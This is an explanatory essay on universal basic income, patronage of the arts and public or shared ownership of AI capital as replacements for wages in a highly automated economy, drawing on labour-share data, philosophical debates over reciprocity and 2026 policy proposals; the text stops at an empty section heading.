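# Universal basic income and patronage of the arts as alternatives to wages in a highly automated economy

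## What wages do, and what basic income and patronage would put in their place

Most households in market economies live on wages, the money an employer pays someone for time and effort. Universal basic income (UBI) and patronage of the arts are two possible alternatives if machines come to do most production. UBI is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, regardless of means or willingness to work. Patronage is support that a person, crowd, foundation or state gives to an artist's living or work, as distinct from buying finished works in a market. Both ideas are far older than artificial intelligence. How well either would replace wages depends on everything a wage does, not only the income it provides.

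A wage does three things. When a bus company pays a driver, it buys output (hours of driving), and the rate it offers draws people toward the job or away from it. The wage also distributes purchasing power, allowing the driver's household to buy bread and shoes that other people made. Finally, it gives the driver a claim that others recognise as earned, so nobody asks the driver to justify having it, as people do with a benefit cheque or, sometimes, an inheritance.

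Now suppose the bus drives itself. Passengers still pay for rides, and the money now goes to whoever owns the vehicle and its software. The town has as many bus rides as before, but the driver's household has lost its purchasing power and the driver has lost the standing that came from earning it.

Economists worry mostly about purchasing power. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats wages as the main way income is distributed among people, a role that would shrink if workers' share of national income fell steeply. A more popular version of the worry is that businesses will lose their customers if jobs stop providing purchasing power and nothing else does so instead. Mureithi (2026) attributes this argument to the futurist Martin Ford in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income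 Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. The argument about lost customers is probably the weaker one, since the owners of the machines can spend or invest what they no longer pay in wages, but the question of who gets to consume remains either way.

The economist Branko Milanovic (2025) points out that labour income takes exertion, while capital income requires only that the owner move money from one account to another. Courts still enforce the claims of shareholders and heirs. People accept some incomes as legitimate because of effort and others because of property, and any scheme that pays people who have done nothing in particular that month needs its own justification.

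### Who owns the machines

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, meaning the machines, buildings, computers and robots used in production and the financial claims on them. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, the labour share is labour compensation divided by the sector's output in current dollars. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The 2026 figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that if the year ends that way, 2026 will be the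 only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The bureau's series has fallen by eleven percentage points since 2000, and roughly ten of those points were lost by mid-2025. It fell by 1.8%, or about one point, over the following year, so these numbers are not a measure of AI's effect. Not all income outside pay is profit, either. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, points out that national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would collect if they let their own homes. Rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%.

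A falling labour share matters more because people own capital less evenly than they own the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues argue that this is because everyone has exactly one brain and has to do cognitive work in person, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it to heirs. Skills differ, but within a fairly narrow range compared with capital holdings.

The usual yardstick is the Gini coefficient. Pick two people at random, take the gap between their incomes, and average that gap over all possible pairs. Then

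$$G = \frac{\text{average gap between two people}}{2 \times \text{average income}}$$

The result is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The average gap between two random Americans is therefore 84% of the average income, 150% of the average wealth, and more than 180% of the average stock holding.

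Some of these figures are more reliable than others. For wealth, Trammell originally cited 0.83 from a UBS report that is no longer online, then replaced it, suspecting an error. The stock figure is inferred, as there seem to be no direct estimates. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of public stock, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini would be 0.90, but holdings within the top 1% are surely very uneven, so the true value is probably higher. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) series is consistent with this, with 1.1% for the bottom half in early 2026. The income figure depends on who and what is counted. Labour income alone is also far from equal, at 0.55 to 0.6 by Milanovic's calculation, because that ranking includes people with no wages.

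Most US households receive very little capital income. Milanovic calculates from 2022 survey data that 59% received less than $100 per person that year from financial property. The median was $21.89 per person, compared with about $122,000 in the top percentile, and surveys tend to miss the very rich.

If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to that of wealth, around 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell expects the actual figure to be higher than 0.75, because houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and cheap houses contribute nothing to automated production.

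### The substitutes

BIEN's *About basic income* defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment to every individual, rather than to households, without a means test or work requirement. The definition does not specify the source of funding or the amount, so ten dollars a month would qualify.

A guaranteed income is unconditional cash for a selected group, such as low earners, single parents or artists. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* distinguishes it from universal basic income (UBI). The distinction matters because most "UBI pilots" are guaranteed incomes, which can show what some people do with the money but not what happens to prices, wages or taxes when everybody gets it.

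The negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman defended in the 1960s, is a payment that is largest for people with no income and shrinks as earnings rise. Suppose the full payment is $1,000 a month and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $1,000, someone who earns $1,000 gets $500, and someone who earns $2,000 gets nothing. A UBI of $1,000 with a 50% tax on all earnings leaves each of these people with the same total income, which is why Stanford's page calls the negative income tax a "cousin" of UBI. The two differ in administration, because a UBI pays everyone the full sum first and collects tax on earnings later, while a negative income tax requires the authorities to know a person's earnings before they can pay the right amount.

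Universal basic capital would give everyone a share in productive assets, so that people receive income as a return on ownership. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares or accumulate other people's, or the equalising effect would collapse. A public wealth fund is similar. It is a state-run investment fund whose returns can go to residents as a dividend. Alaska has paid all its residents an annual dividend from oil money since 1982, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) recounts. This could count equally well as public ownership or as a small basic income.

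Unlike wages and basic income, patronage takes several forms. A patron may commission a particular work, fund a project, pay a monthly subscription for an artist's output, or cover the artist's living expenses. The table compares the two extremes with an ordinary wage.

| | Who receives it | On what condition | Who pays | From what source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | Employees | Doing the work | An employer | Mostly sales of what the employees help produce |
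| Universal basic income | Every member of a society | None | The state | Left open: taxes, or returns on a public fund |
| Guaranteed income | A selected group | Belonging to the group; no work required | A government or foundation | Public budgets or donations |
| Negative income tax | People below a set income | Low earnings; the payment shrinks as they rise | The state, through the tax system | Taxes |
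| Universal basic capital | Everyone | Holding a share that cannot be sold | Companies, or a fund that owns them | Profits and other returns on capital |
| Patronage: commission | A chosen artist | Delivering the work | A person, crowd, foundation or state | Private wealth, donations or taxes |
| Patronage: stipend for life | A chosen artist | Selection, typically for past work | A person, foundation or state | Private wealth, donations or taxes |

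UBI, universal basic capital and a stipend for life separate income from labour time completely, because the payment is the same however many hours the recipient works. A guaranteed income does so too, but only for the people selected and only while the programme lasts, and a pay rise can end it if the organisers recheck incomes. A negative income tax separates the two only partly, since nobody has to work to receive it but every hour of paid work reduces the payment. A commission still pays for work. The artist has to produce the mural to be paid, although the patron may not care whether it took a week or a year. Project grants and monthly subscriptions fall between a commission and a lifelong stipend, depending on how much new work the patron expects.

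The discussion so far concerns the recipient's labour, but an income may also depend on other people's. If a government funds a UBI by taxing wages, its revenue would shrink as wages fell, which is when people would need the payment most. To be fully independent of labour, an income must also be funded from something other than wages.

UBI and patronage replace different functions of the wage. A universal payment distributes purchasing power but buys no output, and it is an open question whether other people will regard it as deserved. Advocates have long argued that it is. Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen at adulthood in 1797, and the economist James Meade proposed a "social dividend" in the 1930s. Both held that part of a society's wealth is the common product of everyone, or of earlier generations, so each person is owed a share. Patronage is closer to a wage in that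 the patron pays in the hope of getting art, and the artist can point to the art as the reason for the money. But patrons choose whom they support, and patronage has so far hardly been tried as a way of distributing purchasing power to a whole population.

### Why the debate came back

Fear that machines would take people's jobs had already revived interest in basic income around 2016, and Andrew Yang campaigned for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on $1,000 a month for every American adult. The more recent concern is AI. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform was doubling every seven months. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 87,000 job cuts in the United States between January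 and May 2026 for which employers gave AI as the reason. That is a small number in a workforce of more than 160 million, and it depends on the reasons employers choose to give. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects statements from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who all expect some form of income support or shared ownership to be necessary if AI displaces enough labour. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, traditionally cautious about basic income, has since said that the question deserves serious consideration, although the head of the country's employment agency expects AI to create about as many jobs as it eliminates (Mureithi, 2026, *AI, the Future of Work*). In the United States, the idea had gained enough support among Democrats by November 2026 that Joshua Bandoch and Kevin Corinth (2026), in *Universal Basic Income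 Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, urged the incoming Congress to drop it in favour of work incentives, training and apprenticeships.

This has led to four positions. The first is to give everyone cash. The second is to give people shares in the machines, on the grounds that whoever owns the capital will get the income. The third is patronage, which would pay people for making things that others value even when there is no market for them. The fourth is to keep paid work central, if necessary through a job guarantee, which is a standing public offer of paid work to anyone who wants it.

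Supporters of basic income and patronage disagree about facts as much as about values. Whether wages will fail at all depends largely on whether AI becomes transformative, meaning able to do every economically valuable task better than people, so that human labour is no longer essential to production. For the question of who would pay, the key quantity is public capture, the fraction of AI-generated capital income that a government obtains through taxes, fees or ownership. One possible source is a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models based on the units of text or data they process. Other questions are what people do once their income is guaranteed, particularly whether they stop working, and whether life without a job goes well even with enough money. There are also two political questions: who would control the payments once employers no longer need workers, and how a society could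 move away from wages without leaving people unsupported during the transition.

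## The case for an unconditional income for everyone

### The sums for one household

Take an adult who lives alone in a country that pays everyone $12,000 a year and taxes all other income at a flat 30%. The grant matches the $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang proposed. At the end of the year this person has

$$\text{final income} = 12{,}000 + 0.7 \times \text{earnings}$$

With a $12,000 grant and a flat 30% income tax, someone who earns $20,000 pays $6,000 in tax and ends with $26,000. Someone who earns $80,000 pays $24,000 and ends with $68,000. At $40,000 the tax equals the grant, so income is unchanged. The rich therefore receive the grant, but everyone who earns more than $40,000 pays more in tax than the grant gives them.

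A negative income tax leaves people with the same income as a $12,000 basic income and a 30% tax on all earnings if its payment starts at $12,000, shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar earned, and comes with a 30% tax on earnings above $40,000.

| Earnings | Tax under the UBI | Under the negative income tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $6,000 | Receives $6,000 | $26,000 |
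| $40,000 | $12,000 | Neither pays nor receives | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | $24,000 | Pays $12,000 | $68,000 |

The two schemes differ in practice. Suppose the person earning $20,000 loses their job in March. Under the UBI, the next $1,000 arrives in April as usual. Under a negative income tax, an office has to learn about the lost job and recalculate. If it works from annual tax returns, the money may come a year late. Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, consider upfront payment the best remedy for people who never claim their benefits or claim them late. Upfront payment also makes a short or uncertain job less risky to accept, since the money keeps coming if the job ends. A UBI should carry less stigma too, because receiving a payment that everyone gets reveals nothing about the recipient.

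Negative income taxes also usually assess whole households. A UBI goes to individuals, so two people who move in together keep what they save on rent, and neither depends on the other for an income. A state could remove much of this difference by running a negative income tax monthly and person by person. Politicians may prefer a negative income tax because the gross sums are smaller. For the $20,000 earner, the state pays out $6,000 rather than paying $12,000 and taking $6,000 back. In 2017 Benoît Hamon won the French Socialists' presidential primary with a proposal for a "universal income", then changed it into what was effectively a negative income tax. Van Parijs and Vanderborght suspect that this confused people, who could not see how tax cuts would fund a universal income.

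Both schemes need income to tax. If the 30% tax pays for the grants and nothing else, average income has to be $40,000 per adult. If $30,000 of this comes from wages and $10,000 from property, wages contribute $9,000 towards each grant and property $3,000. If wages fell to zero and property income stayed the same, the tax could fund a grant of only $3,000. But if the machines kept production up, the missing $30,000 would go to their owners, and a 30% tax on all income would still raise $12,000 per adult, provided that the state taxed profits as thoroughly as wages and the owners could not move them out of its reach. A tax on wages alone would raise nothing. Growiec and colleagues give labour, capital and AI separate tax rates in their model of income, and when the wage reaches zero, the labour term drops out along with its tax.

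Even if the grant survives, the households are much worse off. Unless they own assets that produce income, the person who used to end the year with $26,000 and the person who used to have $68,000 now each have $12,000. The grant used to supplement their wages and is now their entire income. Anyone arguing for a UBI in a highly automated economy therefore has to justify far more than a modest top-up.

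### Freedom, inheritance and the power to refuse

The Belgian philosopher Van Parijs made the best-known case in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He defines real freedom as the freedom to do whatever one might want to do, which takes means as well as rights. A legal right to travel is of little use to someone who cannot afford the fare. Van Parijs holds that a just society gives as much real freedom as possible to the people who have least of it, and concludes that the state should pay the highest unconditional income it can sustain. A tax high enough to make people stop working or investing would shrink the grants of later years, which limits how high the income can be. It could be more or less than people need to meet their basic needs.

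Some of the UBI could also come as services. To decide how much, Van Parijs and Vanderborght imagine people who know nothing about their own health or talents and have only the UBI to live on. The state should provide as health care and education whatever part of the UBI these people would choose to receive that way.

Van Parijs argues that the state is entitled to hand this money out because most income in rich countries is not really created by the people who receive it. A bus driver today earns far more than an equally diligent driver of a horse-drawn bus did, mainly because other people developed engines, roads and a working legal system. Van Parijs and Vanderborght call this wealth a "common patrimony" to which each person has an equal claim. They regard most of today's incomes as gifts that people collect very unequally through their economic activity.

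Jobs are part of the inheritance. Employers often pay more than they need to, because well-paid workers are more loyal and try harder. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. If a firm pays $25 an hour for work that qualified people would do for $20, it will have more applicants than vacancies, and those it hires will get an extra $5 an hour that the others would also have taken. Van Parijs treats this extra pay as a scarce asset that the state may tax and share.

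*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the inheritance argument to AI. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because developers draw on a "global tree of knowledge". This includes earlier generations' discoveries and what people contribute now, from teaching and public research to mining rare earths. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to such arguments that people do not owe payment merely because they benefit from something others have made freely available. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do not benefit passively, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to build commercial products. Another objection is that young children and remote islanders have contributed nothing to AI. They reply that nobody could measure each person's contribution,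 so the best practical approach is to spread the benefits to all. They add that a fully universal claim may need a further premise, such as Thomas Paine's view that the earth in its natural state belongs to everyone.

I would be odd for such an inheritance to stop at a national border.

Growiec and colleagues, citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari, accept that if machines could do all labour, the world would need a globally administered UBI, which no government is offering. The inheritance argument also doesn't favour cash over other ways of sharing the benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention published research, free access and public services, and leave open how much each person should get.

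Karl Widerquist, another philosopher who supports basic income, finds a similar gap in the argument from real freedom. Roads, health care and guaranteed jobs also let people do things they might want to do, and nobody knows how to add these freedoms up and show that cash provides the most. Widerquist (2011), in *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, starts instead from the difference between a free person and an unfree one, such as a slave or a serf. A free person can refuse to serve others. People who own nothing can refuse any particular employer, but they cannot refuse all of them, because governments and private owners control all the land and resources they would need to support themselves.

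*Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2013) illustrates this with a casino in the Nevada desert. The games are unfair, but the casino is surrounded by open land and anyone can stay away. Years later it has expanded to cover the whole state. The owners of each gambling house still tell visitors that they are free to leave, but visitors can only go to another house, and they have to work for one of the owners to eat.

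On this view a basic income replaces the open land, and it must be enough to live on. It lets a worker refuse a bad job, a parent leave a spouse who controls the money, and a disabled person avoid intrusive officials. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think the freedom to say no comes in degrees, so even a grant that covers half of a person's needs would be worth having. Widerquist thinks a person who still has to take whatever work is on offer is not yet free. If rent and food cost $15,000 a year, Van Parijs and Vanderborght would consider a $12,000 grant worthwhile, while Widerquist would consider it too small to make a person free.

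### The argument from automation

Neither case depends on machines taking people's jobs. Van Parijs and Vanderborght write that their case is "emphatically not" based on the idea that the robots are coming, although they think technical change strengthens it. Widerquist (2026) argues in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that low pay and insecure work made a UBI necessary long ago.

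In the simpler version that most people have heard, automation will make most human work superfluous, society should support the people whose work is superfluous, and so some of the gains should fund UBI. Nieswandt (2020) sets out this argument in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* in order to reject it, and names Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) as one of its sources. Earlier machines eliminated the jobs of typists and weavers, but people moved into new occupations. Ford's claim that this time is different holds only if AI is versatile enough to take over the new occupations as well. Yang's campaign relied on a more immediate version, in which automation had already destroyed manufacturing jobs and would soon reach truck drivers, shop workers and call-centre staff.

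In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argues that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, long-term income support will probably be necessary for "a significant fraction of the labor force", though not necessarily for everyone. Amodei names two possible mechanisms, universal capital accounts and a UBI funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. In the essay, which Anthropic published alongside a policy framework for job displacement, Amodei calls lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous, and favours trying wage insurance and incentives to retain staff before any permanent income support. Amodei also considers people's need for meaning and purpose ultimately more important than their need for money, and doubts that policy can meet that need directly.

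Elon Musk promises a more generous income but gives fewer details. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, reported that he predicted a "universal high income" in November 2023. In posts in April 2026, he added that the federal government should issue the cheques and that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would make output grow by far more than the money supply, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. The posts give no amount, starting date or tax. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, notes that Musk has said little else about how the income would work. Musk also expects money to become irrelevant, which makes the purpose of the cheques unclear.

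Widerquist regards "universal high income" as a new name for a generous UBI, since UBI supporters have argued for decades for the highest sustainable amount. The more serious problem is that the proposal doesn't include a tax. Output might grow fast enough to prevent inflation for a while, but Widerquist calls relying on that every year wishful thinking and expects that the state would eventually have to tax the wealthy to restrain their spending.

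Nieswandt doubts that automation will cause mass unemployment, partly because of a now outdated view that AI can only do narrow, repetitive tasks. Nieswandt's criticism that the automation argument makes a UBI a form of charity has held up better. The argument justifies the payments by people's inability to work, as with existing welfare benefits, and assumes that the owners of the machines are entitled to all the income from them. Owners as a group also cannot profit from a UBI by gaining customers. If shoe manufacturers hold all the wealth, they have to fund the grants that other people use to buy their shoes, so they might as well give the shoes away.

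### Workers and surfers

The main moral objection to an unconditional income is that it violates reciprocity, the principle that people who take from a common effort should also contribute to it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The goods that people buy with the grant exist because other people worked to make them.
2. Someone who takes a share of those goods, and is able to contribute, owes a contribution in return.
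3. An unconditional income also goes to people who are able to contribute and choose not to.
4. Those people live off the workers, which is unfair to the workers.

The political theorist Jon Elster wrote in 1986 that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others." In *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income*, White (1997) describes this as exploitation, with citizens who don't work free-riding on those who do.

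The standard example for this objection, the surfer, comes from the liberal philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that social institutions should favour the worst off. If income is the measure, someone who could earn a good living but surfs all day seems to qualify for help. Rawls therefore counted leisure as a benefit too, so that the surfer's free time makes up for the missing income. *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) quotes a 1988 footnote in which he concluded that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no claim to public funds.

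One possible reply to the reciprocity objection is that a surfer could decline the grant and owe nothing. Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, argues that the objection therefore needs a different form, in which reciprocity limits what people owe each other in the first place. Workers would have a duty to share with people who do their part or cannot, but not with people who refuse.

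Van Parijs replied to Rawls in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), mainly by denying the first step of the argument. He argues that much of what the grant buys exists because of inherited technology and other gifts, not because of the efforts of today's workers. If two sisters inherit a house and rent it out, the one who surfs is entitled to half the rent, and the one with a job cannot complain that she is being exploited. The worker also still ends up with more money than the surfer. In the example above, the surfer has $12,000 and the person earning $20,000 has $26,000. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think the worker should have more.

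Some defenders of an unconditional income accept that reciprocity governs particular joint projects, such as cooking a family meal or organising a street party, where those who benefit should help. But they argue that the distribution of basic entitlements comes before any such project. They also point out that a strict work test enforces reciprocity badly, because it ignores unpaid care, most of which women do, and cannot reliably tell people who are unable to work from people who are unwilling.

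A state could instead attach the shared wealth to work by offering everyone a job with an income. Van Parijs and Vanderborght respond that it could equally well pay people according to how often they pray or jump on one foot, and that a liberal state should be neutral between ways of life. Widerquist rejects this reply because the objection concerns who has earned the resources, and nobody expects the state to be neutral between thieves and their victims. Widerquist seems right, because neutrality is a good rule for dividing what already belongs to everyone, and the inheritance argument must first show that these resources do.

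*Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* recounts White's answer to the claim about jobs, which is that a job yields nothing unless somebody does the work. The sisters can collect rent on their house without working, but a bus driver has to drive the route to earn anything from it. Van Parijs and Vanderborght decline to separate effort from luck one job at a time, and rely on the highest sustainable tax to leave workers enough. But that rate depends on how people respond to taxes, so it could easily take more or less than the inherited part of a wage.

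Widerquist instead argues that property owners are the ones who violate reciprocity, because they have fenced off resources that everyone could once use and paid nothing to the people they excluded. On this view, a basic income would repay people without property for respecting the fences, so they would not be getting something for nothing. *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* adds that people with enough assets have never had to choose between working and starving. However, what a person could get from a share of wild land, without modern technology, might be much less than a decent living today, so Widerquist's argument probably needs some support from the common inheritance argument to justify a full basic income.

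White later became more sympathetic to basic income. *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* finds that three replies, one of them based on inherited assets, together answer the objection powerfully, although there may be other reasons of justice for attaching conditions to the income.

### When there is little work left to refuse

All of this assumes that workers produce most of what the surfer consumes. If machines did nearly everything useful, the surfer would hardly be living off anyone's labour, and Elster's sentence would no longer apply. Lister's version would fail too, because someone no employer wants has not refused to contribute. The economist Robert Skidelsky writes in Project Syndicate that a UBI removes the need to work hard just as automation removes the possibility.

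An economy that is only partly automated is a harder case. If one adult in ten still has a job and taxes on wages fund the grants, each worker has to pay for ten of them, or $120,000 a year, and has a much stronger complaint than any worker has today. If taxes on machine income fund the grants instead, the worker pays nothing to support the surfer. Whether the objection holds therefore depends less on how many people stop working than on whose income the state taxes.

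Everyone could also still do some useful things, such as raising children or keeping old people company, so a critic could ask recipients to do one of them. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would accept a "participation income", which has a broad condition of this kind, as a step towards a UBI, but they doubt that it is workable. They would rather rely on social esteem, which people would still have to earn by being useful to others. *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum 2011) examines how well Van Parijs's support for a work ethos fits with the promise to feed the surfers. With few jobs left, such an ethos would put pressure on people to do things that hardly anyone needs.

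The decline of work also weakens some arguments for a UBI. If people earn a claim on what is produced by contributing to it, those who can no longer contribute may have no claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's appeal to present-day contributions would lose force as AI takes over research and teaching, although their appeal to the knowledge of earlier generations would not. The power to refuse an employer, which Widerquist describes, is worth little to people no employer wants to hire. In the casino story, the owners would no longer force visitors to work for their meals, but they would also have no reason to let them in. People would need access to resources more than ever, but as protection against exclusion rather than forced service.

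Only the owners of the machines would be left to object, and they could hardly complain that others receive an income without working, since they would too. They would have to appeal to their property rights. The automation argument is compatible with those rights, but according to the inheritance argument, part of the machines' income already belongs to everyone. If so, a yearly grant is one way to pay it out, though a legislature could probably cut a grant more easily than it could confiscate shares that people own.

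## The case for owning a share of the machines

Suppose a few families in a town of 1,000 people own machines that earn $40 million a year. A 30% tax on those earnings would pay each resident $12,000 a year. If the residents instead held 30% of the shares in common, and the company that runs the machines paid out all its profit, each would also get $12,000 a year.

If the machines' earnings later doubled, a grant fixed at $12,000 would stay the same until the council voted to raise it, and the families would have good reason to lobby against an increase. The shares would pay $24,000 without a vote, or $6,000 if earnings halved. Growiec and colleagues consider this an important long-run difference between UBI and universal basic capital. Shares grow with the capital stock, whereas someone has to index a UBI.

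In Growiec and colleagues' model, a UBI that is funded by a capital tax and rises with capital income spreads after-tax income just as shared ownership would. But the families still own everything, so they can hide profits, move capital abroad or press for the UBI to grow more slowly than their own income. Growiec and colleagues call this prediction speculative. Shared ownership has a similar weakness, because majority shareholders can shortchange minority ones, for instance by paying themselves fees instead of dividends. Townspeople with 30% of the shares and no say in the company would receive dividends only if the families chose to pay them.

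Shares also work as insurance, a point that Growiec and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. Nobody knows how much income AI will shift from workers to owners. The larger the shift, the more the shares pay and the more people need the money. If the shift is small, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages.

### Meade, Roemer and the ban on selling

By 1964, James Meade, the British economist who had proposed a social dividend in the 1930s, feared that automation would lead to an economy that produced a great deal with little labour, and that a few property owners would receive nearly all of the output. In *Agathotopia* (1989), he suggested that the state own about half of the country's capital, leave the management of companies to others and pay out the profits as a social dividend. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation". Britain's post-war governments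 had done the reverse. They took control of whole industries but had to compensate the former owners, so the state gained little net income.

The American economist John Roemer designed a version with individual holdings in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). Every adult would receive the same number of coupons, and only coupons could buy shares in the mutual funds that own companies. People could switch funds, so fund managers would still have to compete, but nobody could sell their holdings for cash. When people died, their holdings would go back to the state.

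Russia let its citizens sell the privatisation vouchers it gave them in 1992. Many needed money immediately and sold cheaply, and ownership soon became very concentrated. But a ban on transfers stops people from using their share to buy a house or start a business, or leaving it to their children. A share that only yields a yearly payment is much like a UBI funded from profits, except that the holder may have a stronger legal claim to it.

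### How Alaska's fund works

Alaska has the best-known working example. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals goes into a permanent fund. A state corporation invests the fund in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world. The legislature may spend the earnings but not the principal. For decades the formula for residents' dividend was based on half of the fund's earnings, averaged over five years so that one bad year on the markets would not wipe out the payment. Since 2018 the state has instead withdrawn a set percentage of the fund's average value, now 5%. The legislature decides each year how to divide this money between residents and the state budget.

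Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion and paid $1,000 per person in 2025, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill to create a national fund. The holdings amount to about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Paying out five per cent of that would give each resident $6,000, so residents do not receive most of the money they could. The bill's text lists earlier dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024, which vary too much for a household to plan a budget around.

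Alaska's oil lay mostly under state land, so companies paid the state for the right to extract it, and the state didn't have to take anything from anyone. A fund for AI wouldn't start with a public asset like this, so someone has to give the public its shares, or the state has to buy or take them.

### The proposals of 2026

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI released a set of policy proposals (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. On the web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and was considering who should receive research grants of up to $100,000. Critics at Tech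 Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy.

On 30 April, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, Sam Altman told The Atlantic's chief executive that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a prominent supporter of cash payments for years. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities", as quoted by the newsletter writer Nicolle Weeks. Compute is the processing power that AI models run on. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reported that Altman had floated "universal basic compute" in 2024. He suggested that everyone get a share of the computing power of a future model, GPT-7, to use, resell or donate.

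People who need money for rent would sell their slice of computing capacity, so for most people universal basic compute would be a cash payment that depends on the price of computing. If the slice were a fixed number of calculations, it would lose value as chips improved. A fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better and would be close to a share in the machines.

There is a decent argument for owning hardware in particular. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, once AI can do every essential task, it can run on any suitable hardware, so physical capital such as chips and robots is scarce and its share of income approaches 100%. The share going to AI services may soar at first, but then falls towards zero. If this is right, a fund that held only AI developers would eventually have a claim on very little of the economy's income.

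Sanders's bill does cover hardware. It applies to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the public fund to hold 50% of its stock. A company with 100 million shares worth $100 each would issue another 100 million to the fund. It would lose no cash, but each old share would fall to about $50 because it would be a claim on half as much of the company. Companies with other lines of business would first have to separate out their AI business, and the fund would take shares only in that.

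A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the holding allows. These directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's profits. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. But nobody would own a share in their own name, and Congress would decide how to divide the money, so nobody would be entitled to a particular sum.

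Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking site, lists that referral as the bill's last action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

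President Donald Trump has talked about something smaller and voluntary. Fortune (2026), citing the news outlet NOTUS, reported that Altman first pitched government stakes to Trump in early 2025, and that talks in 2026 centred on companies handing over shares, perhaps with dividends for all households. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company, though a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). A week later Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). When TIME asked Trump in October about a national stake, he said "I might" (Cameron, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, 2026).

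The US government owns stakes in 41 private businesses, and Nvidia could be next, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how they might use such stakes after the 2028 election. The stakes have not yet produced a fund that pays households.

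### What a fund could pay

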